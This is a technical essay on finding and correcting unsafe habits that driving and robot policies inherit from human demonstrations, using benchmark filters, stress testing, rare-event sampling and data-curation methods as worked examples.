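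Suppose 60% of the held-back clips of the hidden junction show a rolling stop, and a car that stops ends the clip 8 metres behind one that rolls. A policy that always rolls has an average error of 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 metres, while the safer policy, which always stops, scores worse, with an error of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 metres. Since hidden junctions make up only 0.2% of the clips, the difference in the overall average is about 3 millimetres, which nobody would investigate.

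### A filter that excuses what the driver did

NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, goes further. It simulates what would happen if the car followed the policy's planned path for four seconds, then checks the result for collisions and broken rules. For its second version, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, combine nine sub-scores as

$$\text{score}=\prod_{m\in\text{penalties}} \tilde m\ \times\ \frac{\sum_{m\in\text{averages}} w_m\,\tilde m}{\sum_{m\in\text{averages}} w_m}$$

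The penalties cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction, and traffic-light violations. The weighted average covers time to collision, progress, lane keeping, and two measures of comfort. Because the penalties multiply, a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero.

The tilde marks a filter that compares the policy with the recorded driver first:

$$\tilde m=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the human driver scored } 0 \text{ on } m\\ m(\text{policy}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

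Cao and colleagues added the filter to cancel undeserved penalties. If the map gives the wrong direction for a lane, every policy that uses the lane scores zero. The human driver also scores zero, so the filter removes the penalty. It also removes the penalty when the driver had to enter the opposite lane briefly to pass an obstacle.

The filter becomes a problem when the human driver was simply at fault. If the driver ran a red light, the filter gives every policy full marks for traffic lights in that scene, whether it stops or drives through. Cao and colleagues warn that the filter could hide important failures, since "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety". According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), the filter applies only to recorded scenes, so the synthetic scenes in NAVSIM's second stage don't have this problem. A rolling stop would not lower a policy's score in either stage, because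 none of the nine sub-scores covers stop signs.

The first version of the benchmark, described in *NAVSIM* (2024), dealt with annotation errors differently, by removing scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8. It also removed scenes that were too easy. Driving straight on at constant speed scored 79% on the unfiltered data and 22% after filtering. But the filtering also removed the scenes where people had driven worst by the benchmark's own measures.

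*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme failure of the newer filter. On 12,146 scenes, a planner that received no information about other road users and always drove straight ahead scored 79.6 out of 100, while a replay of the human drivers scored 74.0. With certain versions of its supporting software, NAVSIM miscalculated speeds and sent nearly every simulated car kilometres off the road, including the human replay. The replay then failed the road and lane checks almost everywhere, so the filter passed every planner. When the team calculated speeds directly from positions and left the filter on, the human replay scored 88.9 and the straight-ahead planner 13.3.

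A numerical fault, not bad driving, triggered this result, and Wei and colleagues can't say how many published scores it affected. But the filter uses only the human's score, so it treats a justified exception, a software error and a bad habit the same way. Developers still compete on the benchmark. In April 2026, the planner from *DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) led the benchmark's harder public leaderboard with 55.5 out of 100.

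### When the filter writes training labels

The filter has a larger effect on planners that learn from NAVSIM's scores. GTRS-Dense, for example, learns to predict how each of 16,384 candidate paths would score, then chooses among them. The program that produces its training labels applies the same filter. If the human driver scored zero on lane keeping, the program marks all 16,384 candidates as passing that check.

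In *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) regenerated the labels without the filter for all 103,288 training scenes and compared them with the original labels. The table counts the scenes in which the driver scored zero and the filter replaced the labels.

| Sub-score | Scenes |
| --- | --- |
| Lane keeping | 9,982 |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 |
| Driving direction | 876 |
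| Time to collision | 18 |
| At-fault collision | 10 |

In 11,237 scenes (10.9%), the filter erased a difference between good and bad candidates that the planner would otherwise have learned from. It changed only 1.4% of training labels overall, but in the typical scene where it replaced the lane-keeping labels, 14,391 of the 16,384 candidates (88%) had been failing. As with rolling stops, the overall rate is much lower than the rate within the affected situations.

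Most of these cases are probably harmless. A path fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of the route for about two seconds outside a junction, and drivers often have good reasons for that. An auditor could start with the 2,156 traffic-light scenes, which the filter has already flagged as apparent human violations. Some presumably come from wrong labels and others from drivers who ran the light, and the counts don't separate them.

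The trained planner was much worse at judging lane keeping in scenes where the driver had scored zero on it. In new scenes of this kind, it typically ranked a random passing path above a random failing one 71% of the time, compared with 98% in similar scenes where the driver had not scored zero. A second planner trained on the same labels showed almost the same gap.

Guo, Yang and colleagues then trained GTRS-Dense for 300 more steps on either the original or the restored labels. The restored labels improved its ranking in the affected scenes by 11 to 13 percentage points, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. With the filter off during scoring, lane keeping rose by 2.5 to 3.5 points in test scenes where the human had failed a check. The planner's successive plans also became less consistent, especially in those scenes.

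The total score, calculated without the filter, didn't distinguish the two versions, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed both what improved and what got worse. The experiment started from a planner already trained on the altered labels, so training from scratch on restored labels might repair more.

### Testing one rule at a time

Developers can check directly whether a policy obeys a rule by building scenes in which the rule applies. Smirnova and colleagues did this for 34 traffic signs, with an automatic checker for each. They placed the signs on real road layouts from Moscow and ran 17 planners through 5,800 simulated scenes. Many of the scenes are set up to provoke violations. In some, the forbidden road is the shortest way to the destination, and in others a line of cars reaches the junction just as the tested car does.

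Under the main score, a run succeeds only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. The eight standard planners succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0% of runs, averaged across scene types.

| Planner | Reached destination | Collided | Obeyed the sign and arrived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaRL, trained by reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 21.0% | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2, trained by imitation | 56.1% | 43.3% | 5.9% |
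| PlanT-2 with extra training on signs | 74.8% | 12.0% | 72.3% |

CaRL and the retrained PlanT-2 reached their destinations almost equally often, so a benchmark that measured only arrivals would have given them nearly the same score. Collision rates were a better guide overall, but they were almost useless for detecting whether a planner took forbidden routes.

The standard planners had no explicit information about the rules, so their low scores don't show that they had inherited bad habits. When Smirnova and colleagues hid the identity of the signs from the retrained planner, its score fell from 72.8% to 15.4% on a sample of the scenes. The extra training used only demonstrations that came from planners with built-in rules and had passed the checkers. The benchmark tests one sign at a time and leaves out rules that have no sign, such as stopping for a school bus.

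The same approach works for a latent hazard that someone has already identified. At the hidden junction, the test should look for the rolling stop, because collisions are too rare to show up in a few hundred runs. If the policy rolls through 69% of the time, three runs give a 97% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Making rare events happen more often

When nobody knows which act is dangerous, a tester has to search for the harm, and harm is rare. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) shows that the number of ordinary simulated runs needed for a given relative accuracy grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. Importance sampling reduces that number by making dangerous conditions more common in the tests and correcting for this afterwards. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*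 (2024) gives the estimate as

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(A\mid x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $P(A\mid x_i)$ is the chance of a crash in test scene $x_i$, $p(x_i)$ is how often that scene occurs on the road, and $q(x_i)$ is how often the tester chose it.

Suppose a cyclist is crossing on 1% of approaches to the hidden junction, and the policy hits 20% of those cyclists. The true collision rate is then 0.2% of approaches. The tester doesn't know this and compares two ways to use 1,000 runs.

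| | Ordinary traffic | Cyclist in half of the runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected runs with a cyclist | 10 | 500 |
| Expected collisions | 2 | 100 |
| Weight of each collision | 1 | 1% ÷ 50% = 0.02 |
| Average estimate | 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2% | 100 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2% |
| Typical error, relative to the true rate | 71% | 9.5% |

Both methods give the right answer on average, but testing in ordinary traffic would take about 55,000 runs to be as precise. Gains in practice have been smaller. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a complete driving system on a simulated highway and estimated its accident rate 2 to 20 times faster than with ordinary sampling.

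The correction works only if the tests can still produce every kind of event that could cause a crash on the road. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) states this condition formally. If the tester adds cyclists but never includes a child running into the road, the estimate leaves out every collision with a child. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing* also warns that the estimate may not settle on an accurate value when the number of tests is strictly limited.

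Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead of estimating how often they happen. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018), a reinforcement learning program controls the surroundings of the system being tested, for example by deciding how nearby traffic moves. The program is rewarded for causing a failure and for doing so through likely events, so it searches for the most probable route to a failure. Lee used this method to find near mid-air collisions involving a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft.

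*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars. Deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than an older tree-search method did, and did so more efficiently. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, observed that the search tended to find crashes that no driver could have avoided and to repeat the same kinds of crash. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found more failures of more varied kinds.

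Lee also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A developer could use it to compare a policy trained on all the clips with one trained on all but a suspect group. Situations where only the first policy failed would be good places to look for an inherited hazard.

Extrapolation uses the most extreme cases seen in testing to predict worse ones. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test query was to produce an unwanted output. They then fitted a curve to the highest probabilities and extended it to larger numbers of queries. Suppose, for example, that no test produces a dangerous answer, but the worst of 100 queries has a one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing one, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. If the exponent halves again with the next tenfold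 increase, the worst of 10,000 queries would have a one in 100 (10⁻²) chance.

They could predict whether especially bad queries would turn up after release when none had appeared in testing. A curve designed for extreme values, called a Gumbel tail, gave better forecasts than a log-normal curve, which slightly underestimated the extremes and vastly underestimated the frequency of bad queries.

To do the same for driving, a tester would need a graded measure of danger, such as how far the car's stopping distance exceeds the distance its driver can see. The forecast would also depend on the tests resembling real driving conditions. For example, extreme cases at junctions with a clear view might reveal very little about junctions where the view is blocked.

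### Hidden cyclists on demand

The previous sections used an imaginary cyclist to show why a rolling stop is dangerous on an empty road. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates such hazards by adding a pedestrian, cyclist or car to recorded traffic, hidden by other vehicles or by the roadside. The tester chooses when the hazard first becomes visible and when it would reach the tested car's path. The time between the two is the reaction window.

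Of the tests that passed the system's checks, 90.1% to 96.6%, depending on the type of road user, met both chosen times to within 0.2 seconds. The system produced 13,572 usable tests with hidden vehicles from 33,648 driving logs, while replaying the original traffic from those logs produced three. However, only 13.4% of the requests for a hidden vehicle suited the road layout.

Varying the window showed that planners avoid collisions for different reasons. When the window grew from one second to three, the share of tests in which PDM-Closed, a planner that simulates several candidate paths and picks the best, hit cyclists fell from 59.1% to 5.5%. The learned planner LatentDriver did worse with more warning. In 29 situations, it avoided the cyclist with a one-second window but hit the cyclist with a three-second one. In the short-window tests of those situations, it was usually driving about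 a second ahead of the reference car when the cyclist appeared, so it had probably gone past before the cyclist arrived. Testing with only the short window would have counted these cases as successful avoidance.

For each test, Ma and colleagues also searched up to 1,316 manoeuvres for one that would have prevented the collision. In some tests, they found a safe manoeuvre only if the car could have seen the hazard earlier. These tests are the most similar to the hidden junction, where a driver has to slow down before seeing anyone. In 61 such tests with pedestrians, a basic rule-following planner hit the pedestrian every time. A more cautious version hit the pedestrian 11.6% of the time, but it also drove more slowly when no pedestrian was present, typically covering 24 metres in four seconds compared with 41 metres for the basic version.

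The tests can also provide training examples. After further training on ordinary driving logs, LatentDriver hit the hidden road user in 78.4% of the tests where a safe reaction was still possible. The rate fell to 23.7% when half of the training examples were safe manoeuvres from OnCue. But the planner then drove about 13 metres less in eight seconds when nothing was hidden, and it touched other road users in 4.6% of tests, up from 0.4%.

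These collision rates come from situations the researchers built, so they don't show how often such collisions would happen on the road. The recorded traffic also can't react, and the added vehicles often ran into other cars that would have given way in reality.

### What road miles can and can't show

Testing on real roads avoids the errors of a simulator but takes a very long time. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US rate at the time, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The figure follows from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same throughout.

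A decade later, Waymo has covered about that distance. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so this many miles can support a meaningful comparison.

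Waymo's cars have that record even though they repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, because violations that rarely cause injuries hardly affect the injury rate. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180, an 82% reduction. Suppose also that the cars met a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, or 27,000 times, and that one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child. Passing 1% of those buses illegally would cause an expected 0.03 injuries. Even if the cars had illegally passed all of them, the expected number would be 2.7, and the reduction in injury crashes would still round to 82%.

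All of those figures except the mileage and the 82% are made up, but the conclusion holds for any violation that seldom ends in injury. The total also combines miles from different software versions, so the miles driven before a release could hide a fault that the release introduced. To track the school bus problem, an investigator would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered under each software version and how many they passed.

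## What should be done with a hazardous demonstration once it is found?

Suppose an audit has confirmed that drivers roll through hidden junctions in 1,200 of 2,000 clips. Deleting the 1,200 is probably the best response if enough safe clips of the same situation remain. If nearly every driver rolls through, deletion leaves the policy with almost no examples to learn from, and the developer needs one of the other responses.

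| Response | What happens to the 1,200 clips | What the developer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the record | They leave the training data | Enough safe clips of the same situation |
| Delete the unsafe segment | The rest of each clip stays | The moment when the unsafe act begins |
| Correct the action | They stay, with braking in place of rolling | The right action at each moment |
| Keep them as negative examples | The policy learns to avoid what they show | Examples of each kind of hazard |
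| Retrain with a safety reward | They stay, but later training penalises rolling | A rule or score that detects the act |
| Change how people record | Safer clips join or replace them | Drivers who will follow instructions |

### Deleting 1,200 clips

Deleting the unsafe clips leaves 800 clips of hidden junctions, and the driver stops in all of them. The share of hidden-junction clips in which the driver fails to stop therefore falls from 60% to zero. Hidden junctions also become rarer, falling from 0.2% of the log to 0.08%. This probably matters little for this hazard, because the 38,000 clips of other stop signs also show drivers stopping.

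The auditor doesn't have to find every rolling stop. The table assumes that no safe clips go by mistake.

| Rolling stops deleted | Rolling stops left | Within-situation rate | Policy's rate at a temperature of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,200 | 60% | 69% |
| 50% | 600 | 43% | 36% |
| 80% | 240 | 23% | 8% |
| 95% | 60 | 7% | 0.6% |

Once the auditor has deleted more than a third of the rolling stops, a full stop becomes the most likely action, and sharpening reduces the habit instead of strengthening it. But this is only true on average. If the 60 remaining rolling stops all come from junctions hidden by parked vans, drivers may still roll in most of the clips from those junctions, and the policy may too.

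### Filtering robot demonstrations by damage

Household robots provide the fullest test of this kind of filtering. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, added a damage score to two robot simulators. Each tracked object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100 and loses points to excessive force, extreme temperatures or liquid. For force, the loss at each time step is

$$d=\Lambda\,\max(\alpha F_\parallel+\beta F_\perp-\mathcal{E},\,0)$$

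Here $F_\parallel$ is the contact force in line with the object's acceleration, as in a knock, and $F_\perp$ is the remaining force, as in a squeeze. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight these two forces, $\mathcal{E}$ is the load the object can take, and $\Lambda$ is the rate of damage above that load. A wineglass can take a load of 15 and loses 100 points for each unit above that, so a load of 16 destroys it in one step. The robot can take 70 and loses 0.2 points for each unit above that. Heat and liquid also do no damage up to a limit, then damage proportional to the excess.

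People operated a simulated robot remotely in five tasks: shelving a cereal box among bottles and glasses, picking up an egg, adding wood to a lit fire, pouring water near a laptop, and wiping a countertop. They recorded 60 or 90 demonstrations of each task. In half of these, the operator could see a live health bar for each object. Balaji and colleagues then trained policies on five selections of the data:

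- all the demonstrations
- only those recorded with health bars
- only those recorded without health bars
- all except those in which any object's health fell below 95
- all, but without the individual moments that led to more than 5 points of damage in the next eight steps

They ran each policy 30 times per task and counted a run as safe if it finished the task with every object's health above 95. On the countertop task, the policy trained on all the data finished every time but was safe in only 35% of runs. The main danger in that task is that the robot can damage itself by pressing too hard, which a check for a clean countertop would not have detected. Across the five tasks, health bars and both filters made safe completion much more common, with little loss in overall completion.

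The team also transferred policies for the shelving and pouring tasks to a real robot arm and ran each method 20 times in total.

| Outcome on the real robot | Trained on data recorded without health bars | Trained on all data, with damaging demonstrations removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the task | 70% | 75% |
| Completed it safely | 5% | 65% |
| Behaved unsafely | 75% | 15% |

A fall from 15 unsafe runs to 3 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But only the filtered data included demonstrations recorded with health bars, so the improvement combines the effects of filtering and live feedback.

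The result also doesn't show what filtering achieves for rare hazards. Damage was common in these demonstrations, partly because most of the tasks offer a tempting shortcut that breaks something, so 30 runs were enough to see a large change. If hidden junctions make up 0.2% of driving, 30 ordinary runs have only a 6% chance of including one. Every uneventful rolling stop would also get a perfect health score, because nothing gets damaged. To filter those clips, a developer would need a score for danger, such as the stopping-distance check with an imaginary cyclist.

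### What deletion throws away

The main objection to deletion is that a faulty demonstration may also contain something useful, such as a rare situation or a recovery from a mistake. *PGDG* (2026), which generates artificial recovery movements for two-armed robots, cites earlier work showing that standard demonstrations already contain too few failures and corrections.

The number of demonstrations a filter removes can depend heavily on where the developer sets the limit. *RE4* (2026) used a task in which a robot moves a can to a bin. The researchers placed a fixed post in the workspace and discarded every demonstration that the post made invalid. Raising the top of the post by 8 centimetres increased the share of invalid demonstrations from 22.5% to 72.5%. At the height they chose, they discarded 98 of 200 demonstrations.

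Losing that much data doesn't always make a policy worse. *Learning from the Best* (2026) ranked robot demonstrations by how smooth the movements were and trained on only the smoothest. Keeping 50 of 300 demonstrations improved success by 16% on a two-armed transport task, and keeping half improved it by 8% on a tool-hanging task. But these are average success rates, which are weak evidence about recoveries and rare situations, because filtering could remove the only example of an icy junction without visibly changing the average.

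*DiscoDemo* (2026) compared several ways of generating robot demonstrations and found that the trained policy's success was more closely related to the dataset's coverage than to the variety of movements within a single scene. This suggests that a filter should do less harm if it thins out a well-covered situation than if it removes a situation completely.

Deleting unsafe demonstrations can work badly when the unsafe practice is the usual one, as surgical records show. In the Sichuan gallbladder videos, surgeons achieved the critical view of safety in 24 of 160 operations. Deleting the other 136 would leave six operations with serious inflammation, and those six were probably among the easier ones. A policy trained on the remaining videos would have almost no examples of the patients who most need careful surgery.

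### Removing or correcting the unsafe moment

A developer can keep more of the data by cutting out only the unsafe part of a demonstration. Sojib, Ghattas and Begum (2025), in *Curating Non-Expert Demonstrations for Safer Imitation Learning*, point out that removing whole failed demonstrations discards useful segments. They first use BED, the error detector described earlier, to find suspect demonstrations. They then divide the task into subtasks, measure how far each segment is from the typical version of its subtask, and mark the most distant segments as bad. Like BED, this method can miss a segment that most people perform unsafely, because that segment will look typical.

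The cut also has to start early enough. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their filter for individual moments is short-sighted if the window is small. In a driving log with ten frames a second, an eight-step window covers 0.8 seconds, or 3.2 metres at 4 m/s. A car at that speed needs 5.3 metres to stop, including a one-second reaction. Cutting only the last 3.2 metres before the stop line would therefore leave the fast approach in the data, and the policy would learn to reach that point at 4 m/s with no example of what to do next.

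The auditor could also keep the footage of the approach and correct the action, replacing "keep rolling" with "brake" in each frame before the line. The frames after the line would be dropped, since a car that had stopped would never have reached those positions. This would keep all 1,200 views of hidden junctions and add examples of braking from a fast approach, which the 800 clips of full stops may lack. But the auditor must know the right action in every frame, which is fairly easy at a stop sign and much harder in surgery.

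Some methods try to correct demonstrations automatically. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) separates clean from noisy data and uses the clean part to train a model that repairs the rest. According to the paper, autoencoders, a common filtering tool, mainly capture how the majority of samples behave. At the hidden junction, such a filter could classify rolling as clean and the full stops as noise to be repaired.

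Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, try to infer what an imperfect teacher meant to do. Their method, Counter-BC, assumes that the intended action lies within some distance $\Delta$ of the recorded one. It lets the policy choose any action in that range and favours policies that act confidently. The loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\ \sum_{a':\,\|a'-a\|\le\Delta}\bar\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)\,\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)$$

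where $\bar\pi_\theta$ is the policy's own probability, rescaled to add up to 1 within the range. When $\Delta$ is zero, this is ordinary behaviour cloning. A larger $\Delta$ lets the policy ignore more of the teacher's wobbles, but if it is too large the policy becomes too simple and can do worse than ordinary cloning.

Twenty people used a joystick to teach a robot arm to play air hockey, and they sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-centre. Over 50 rounds of training and testing, robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often than those trained with ordinary cloning or two other methods for imperfect data. Counter-BC also beat ordinary cloning by 21% in a simulated can-lifting task that used data from six operators of mixed skill.

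These mistakes were natural, but also common and unintended. Sagheb and Losey assume that all the teachers are trying to show the same behaviour, but a driver who rolls through a stop sign means to do it. Suppose the recorded speeds are 4 m/s for rolling and 0 for stopping. With $\Delta$ set to 2.5 m/s, any speed from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s is within $\Delta$ of both, so the policy could learn a slower roll. With $\Delta$ at 1 m/s the ranges don't overlap, and the policy would probably learn the more common habit of rolling at 4 m/s. Counter-BC is better suited to accidental slips, such as a brief swerve towards a cyclist.

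### Learning from a few unsafe examples

An auditor can delete or correct only the records they have found. Two related methods use a few confirmed unsafe examples to reduce the influence of similar unlabelled records.

The earlier method comes from Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, in *SafeMIL*. It learns a cost $\hat c$ between 0 and 1 for each action in each state. In each training step it draws a group of $K$ known unsafe records, $B_n$, and a group of $K$ unlabelled ones, $B_u$. A group's score is its average total cost, and the method minimises

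$$-\log\frac{e^{\text{Score}(B_n)}}{e^{\text{Score}(B_n)}+e^{\text{Score}(B_u)}}$$

This pushes the unsafe group's score above the unlabelled group's. The comparison makes sense only if the unlabelled group contains something safer. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled records is safe, the chance that a group of $K$ includes at least one safe record is $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. At hidden junctions, where 40% of drivers stop, the chance is 40% for a single clip and 98% for a group of eight. If only 1% stopped, a group of 128 would include a full stop 72% of the time.

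SafeMIL then trains the policy by behaviour cloning, weighting each record $\tau$ by $e^{-C(\tau)/\beta}$, where $C(\tau)$ is its estimated total cost and $\beta$ controls how sharply the weight falls as cost rises. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the method estimates a cost of 3 for a rolling stop and 0.5 for a full stop. Each full stop then counts about 12 times as much as a rolling stop, which lowers the effective within-situation rate of rolling stops from 60% to 11% without deleting any records.

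Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, later added a penalty on the policy's own choices:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\tilde c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big]$$

The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning. In the second, $Q_{\tilde c}$ estimates how much cost will follow from the policy's choice at the start of a run. The symbol $\alpha$ is now a penalty weight, which increases when the policy chooses costlier actions than the demonstrators did. OSIL also allows the unlabelled records to vary in how unsafe they are, instead of dividing them into safe and unsafe.

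Researchers tested both methods on six simulated tasks in which an agent had to keep to a speed limit or avoid marked hazards. With 50 unsafe and 200 unlabelled records, SafeMIL's median safety result was 3.7 times better than that of the best alternative, though an older method was safer on one task. OSIL was about 2.8 times better than its best competitor. Unsafe behaviour was common in the unlabelled data. In OSIL's swimming task, the average unlabelled run had a safety cost of 110, compared with 155 for the runs chosen as unsafe examples. The researchers also chose OSIL's unsafe examples using the simulator's true costs, which an auditor of driving logs wouldn't have.

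OSIL became less safe as the number of unsafe examples fell from 50 to 5, although it still outperformed the alternatives. It also did worse with fewer unlabelled runs, which is some direct evidence that discarding data hurts performance. Mislabelling a fifth of the unsafe examples did less harm, and OSIL again outperformed the alternatives.

A more serious problem arises when the unsafe set lacks some kinds of hazard. When Burnwal and colleagues filled much of the unsafe set with runs that were merely unsuccessful, dangerous behaviour was under-represented and none of the methods learned a safe policy. They warn that an agent may not learn to avoid a behaviour that is missing from the examples. Fifty clips of rolling stops would teach a driving policy little about stopping for school buses. If the unlabelled set contains illegal passes of school buses, training might even make them look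 safer, because it lowers the cost assigned to everything in that set.

The unlabelled clips should also come from the same situation. If an auditor compares rolling stops at hidden junctions with ordinary driving, the method can separate the two groups by the hedge. It could then heavily penalize every clip with a hedge, including the 800 full stops that the policy most needs to copy.

### Retraining with a safety reward

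If a program can recognise the hazard, a developer can leave the demonstrations alone and penalise the policy for repeating it. Dagda and colleagues did this for three rules from Britain's Highway Code, on safe speed, following distance and giving way to vulnerable road users. After imitation training, their policy proposed four actions for each recorded scene. A program predicted the result of each one and gave it a reward of

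$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_r s_r+0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n}-\|a-a^*\|^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of rules that apply, $s_r$ is +1 if the action obeys rule $r$ and −1 if the action breaks it, $n_{\text{pass}}$ is the number of rules obeyed, and $a^*$ is the demonstrator's action. The last term keeps the policy close to the demonstrations.

Whether the policy obeys a rule that the demonstrator breaks depends on the balance between the terms. Suppose one rule applies and obeying it requires changing only the throttle, which ranges from 0 to 1. Copying the demonstrator scores −1. Obeying scores 1.05 minus a penalty of at most 1 for departing from the demonstration, so obeying always scores higher. If that penalty were much heavier, the policy would copy the violation.

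| Measure | After imitation | After the best reinforcement learning method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule violations | 7.07% | 2.41% |
| Giving way (−1 never, +1 always) | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Following distance (same scale) | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Safe speed on icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
| Average steering error | 18.7% | 5.4% |
| Average throttle error | 47.4% | 19.2% |

The policy broke fewer rules and predicted the demonstrator's controls more accurately. However, the demonstrator was an automated driver in a simulator, so the result doesn't show that the policy became more like a human driver. Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from longer training, since the reinforcement stage made 15 passes through the data after four passes of imitation.

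Dagda and colleagues tested the policy on about 3,600 recorded images, and it never drove a car, even in simulation. The best method braked more often than the other two they tried, and these tests can't show whether the extra braking would have held up traffic. When the team left the following-distance rule out of the reward, violations of that rule rose from 5.9% to 8.0%, and violations of the giving-way rule rose from 0% to 4.4%. Leaving out the giving-way rule raised its violations to 6.1%. A hazard that nobody has written a rule for could therefore survive this kind of training, at least in part.

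Balaji and colleagues used their damage score as a penalty instead of a rule. One policy, trained on 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations of moving a cup of water, always completed the task, but only 20% of its runs were safe. Further training with the penalty raised the share of safe runs to 100%. On the shelving task, a method that steered an existing policy without changing its parameters raised safe completion only from 13% to 33%.

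Rolling stops cause harm too rarely for a penalty on damage to work, so the developer would have to penalise the risk itself, for example whenever the car could not stop in time if a cyclist came out from behind a hedge.

### Recording better demonstrations

Live feedback can prevent some hazardous demonstrations from being recorded. The health bars helped operators notice damage that was out of view, such as a bottle falling behind furniture, which made their demonstrations of several tasks significantly safer. A car could similarly warn its driver before a junction marked as hidden on the map. Like a rule, the warning works only for hazards someone has already identified, but it changes the data without anyone reviewing the clips later.

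Re-recording isn't always possible. Surgeons, for example, can't repeat an operation to get a better video. Sagheb and Losey note that some data come from remote users or passive collection, and that an expert might have to review thousands of demonstrations to decide which to replace.

How the developer collects replacements for the hidden-junction clips matters a great deal. About 0.2% of clips from ordinary driving pass a hidden junction, so collecting 1,200 replacements that way would take about 600,000 new clips. If the developer instead sent drivers to known hidden junctions with instructions to stop fully, and each driver passed 20 an hour, collecting 1,200 clips would take 60 hours of driving.
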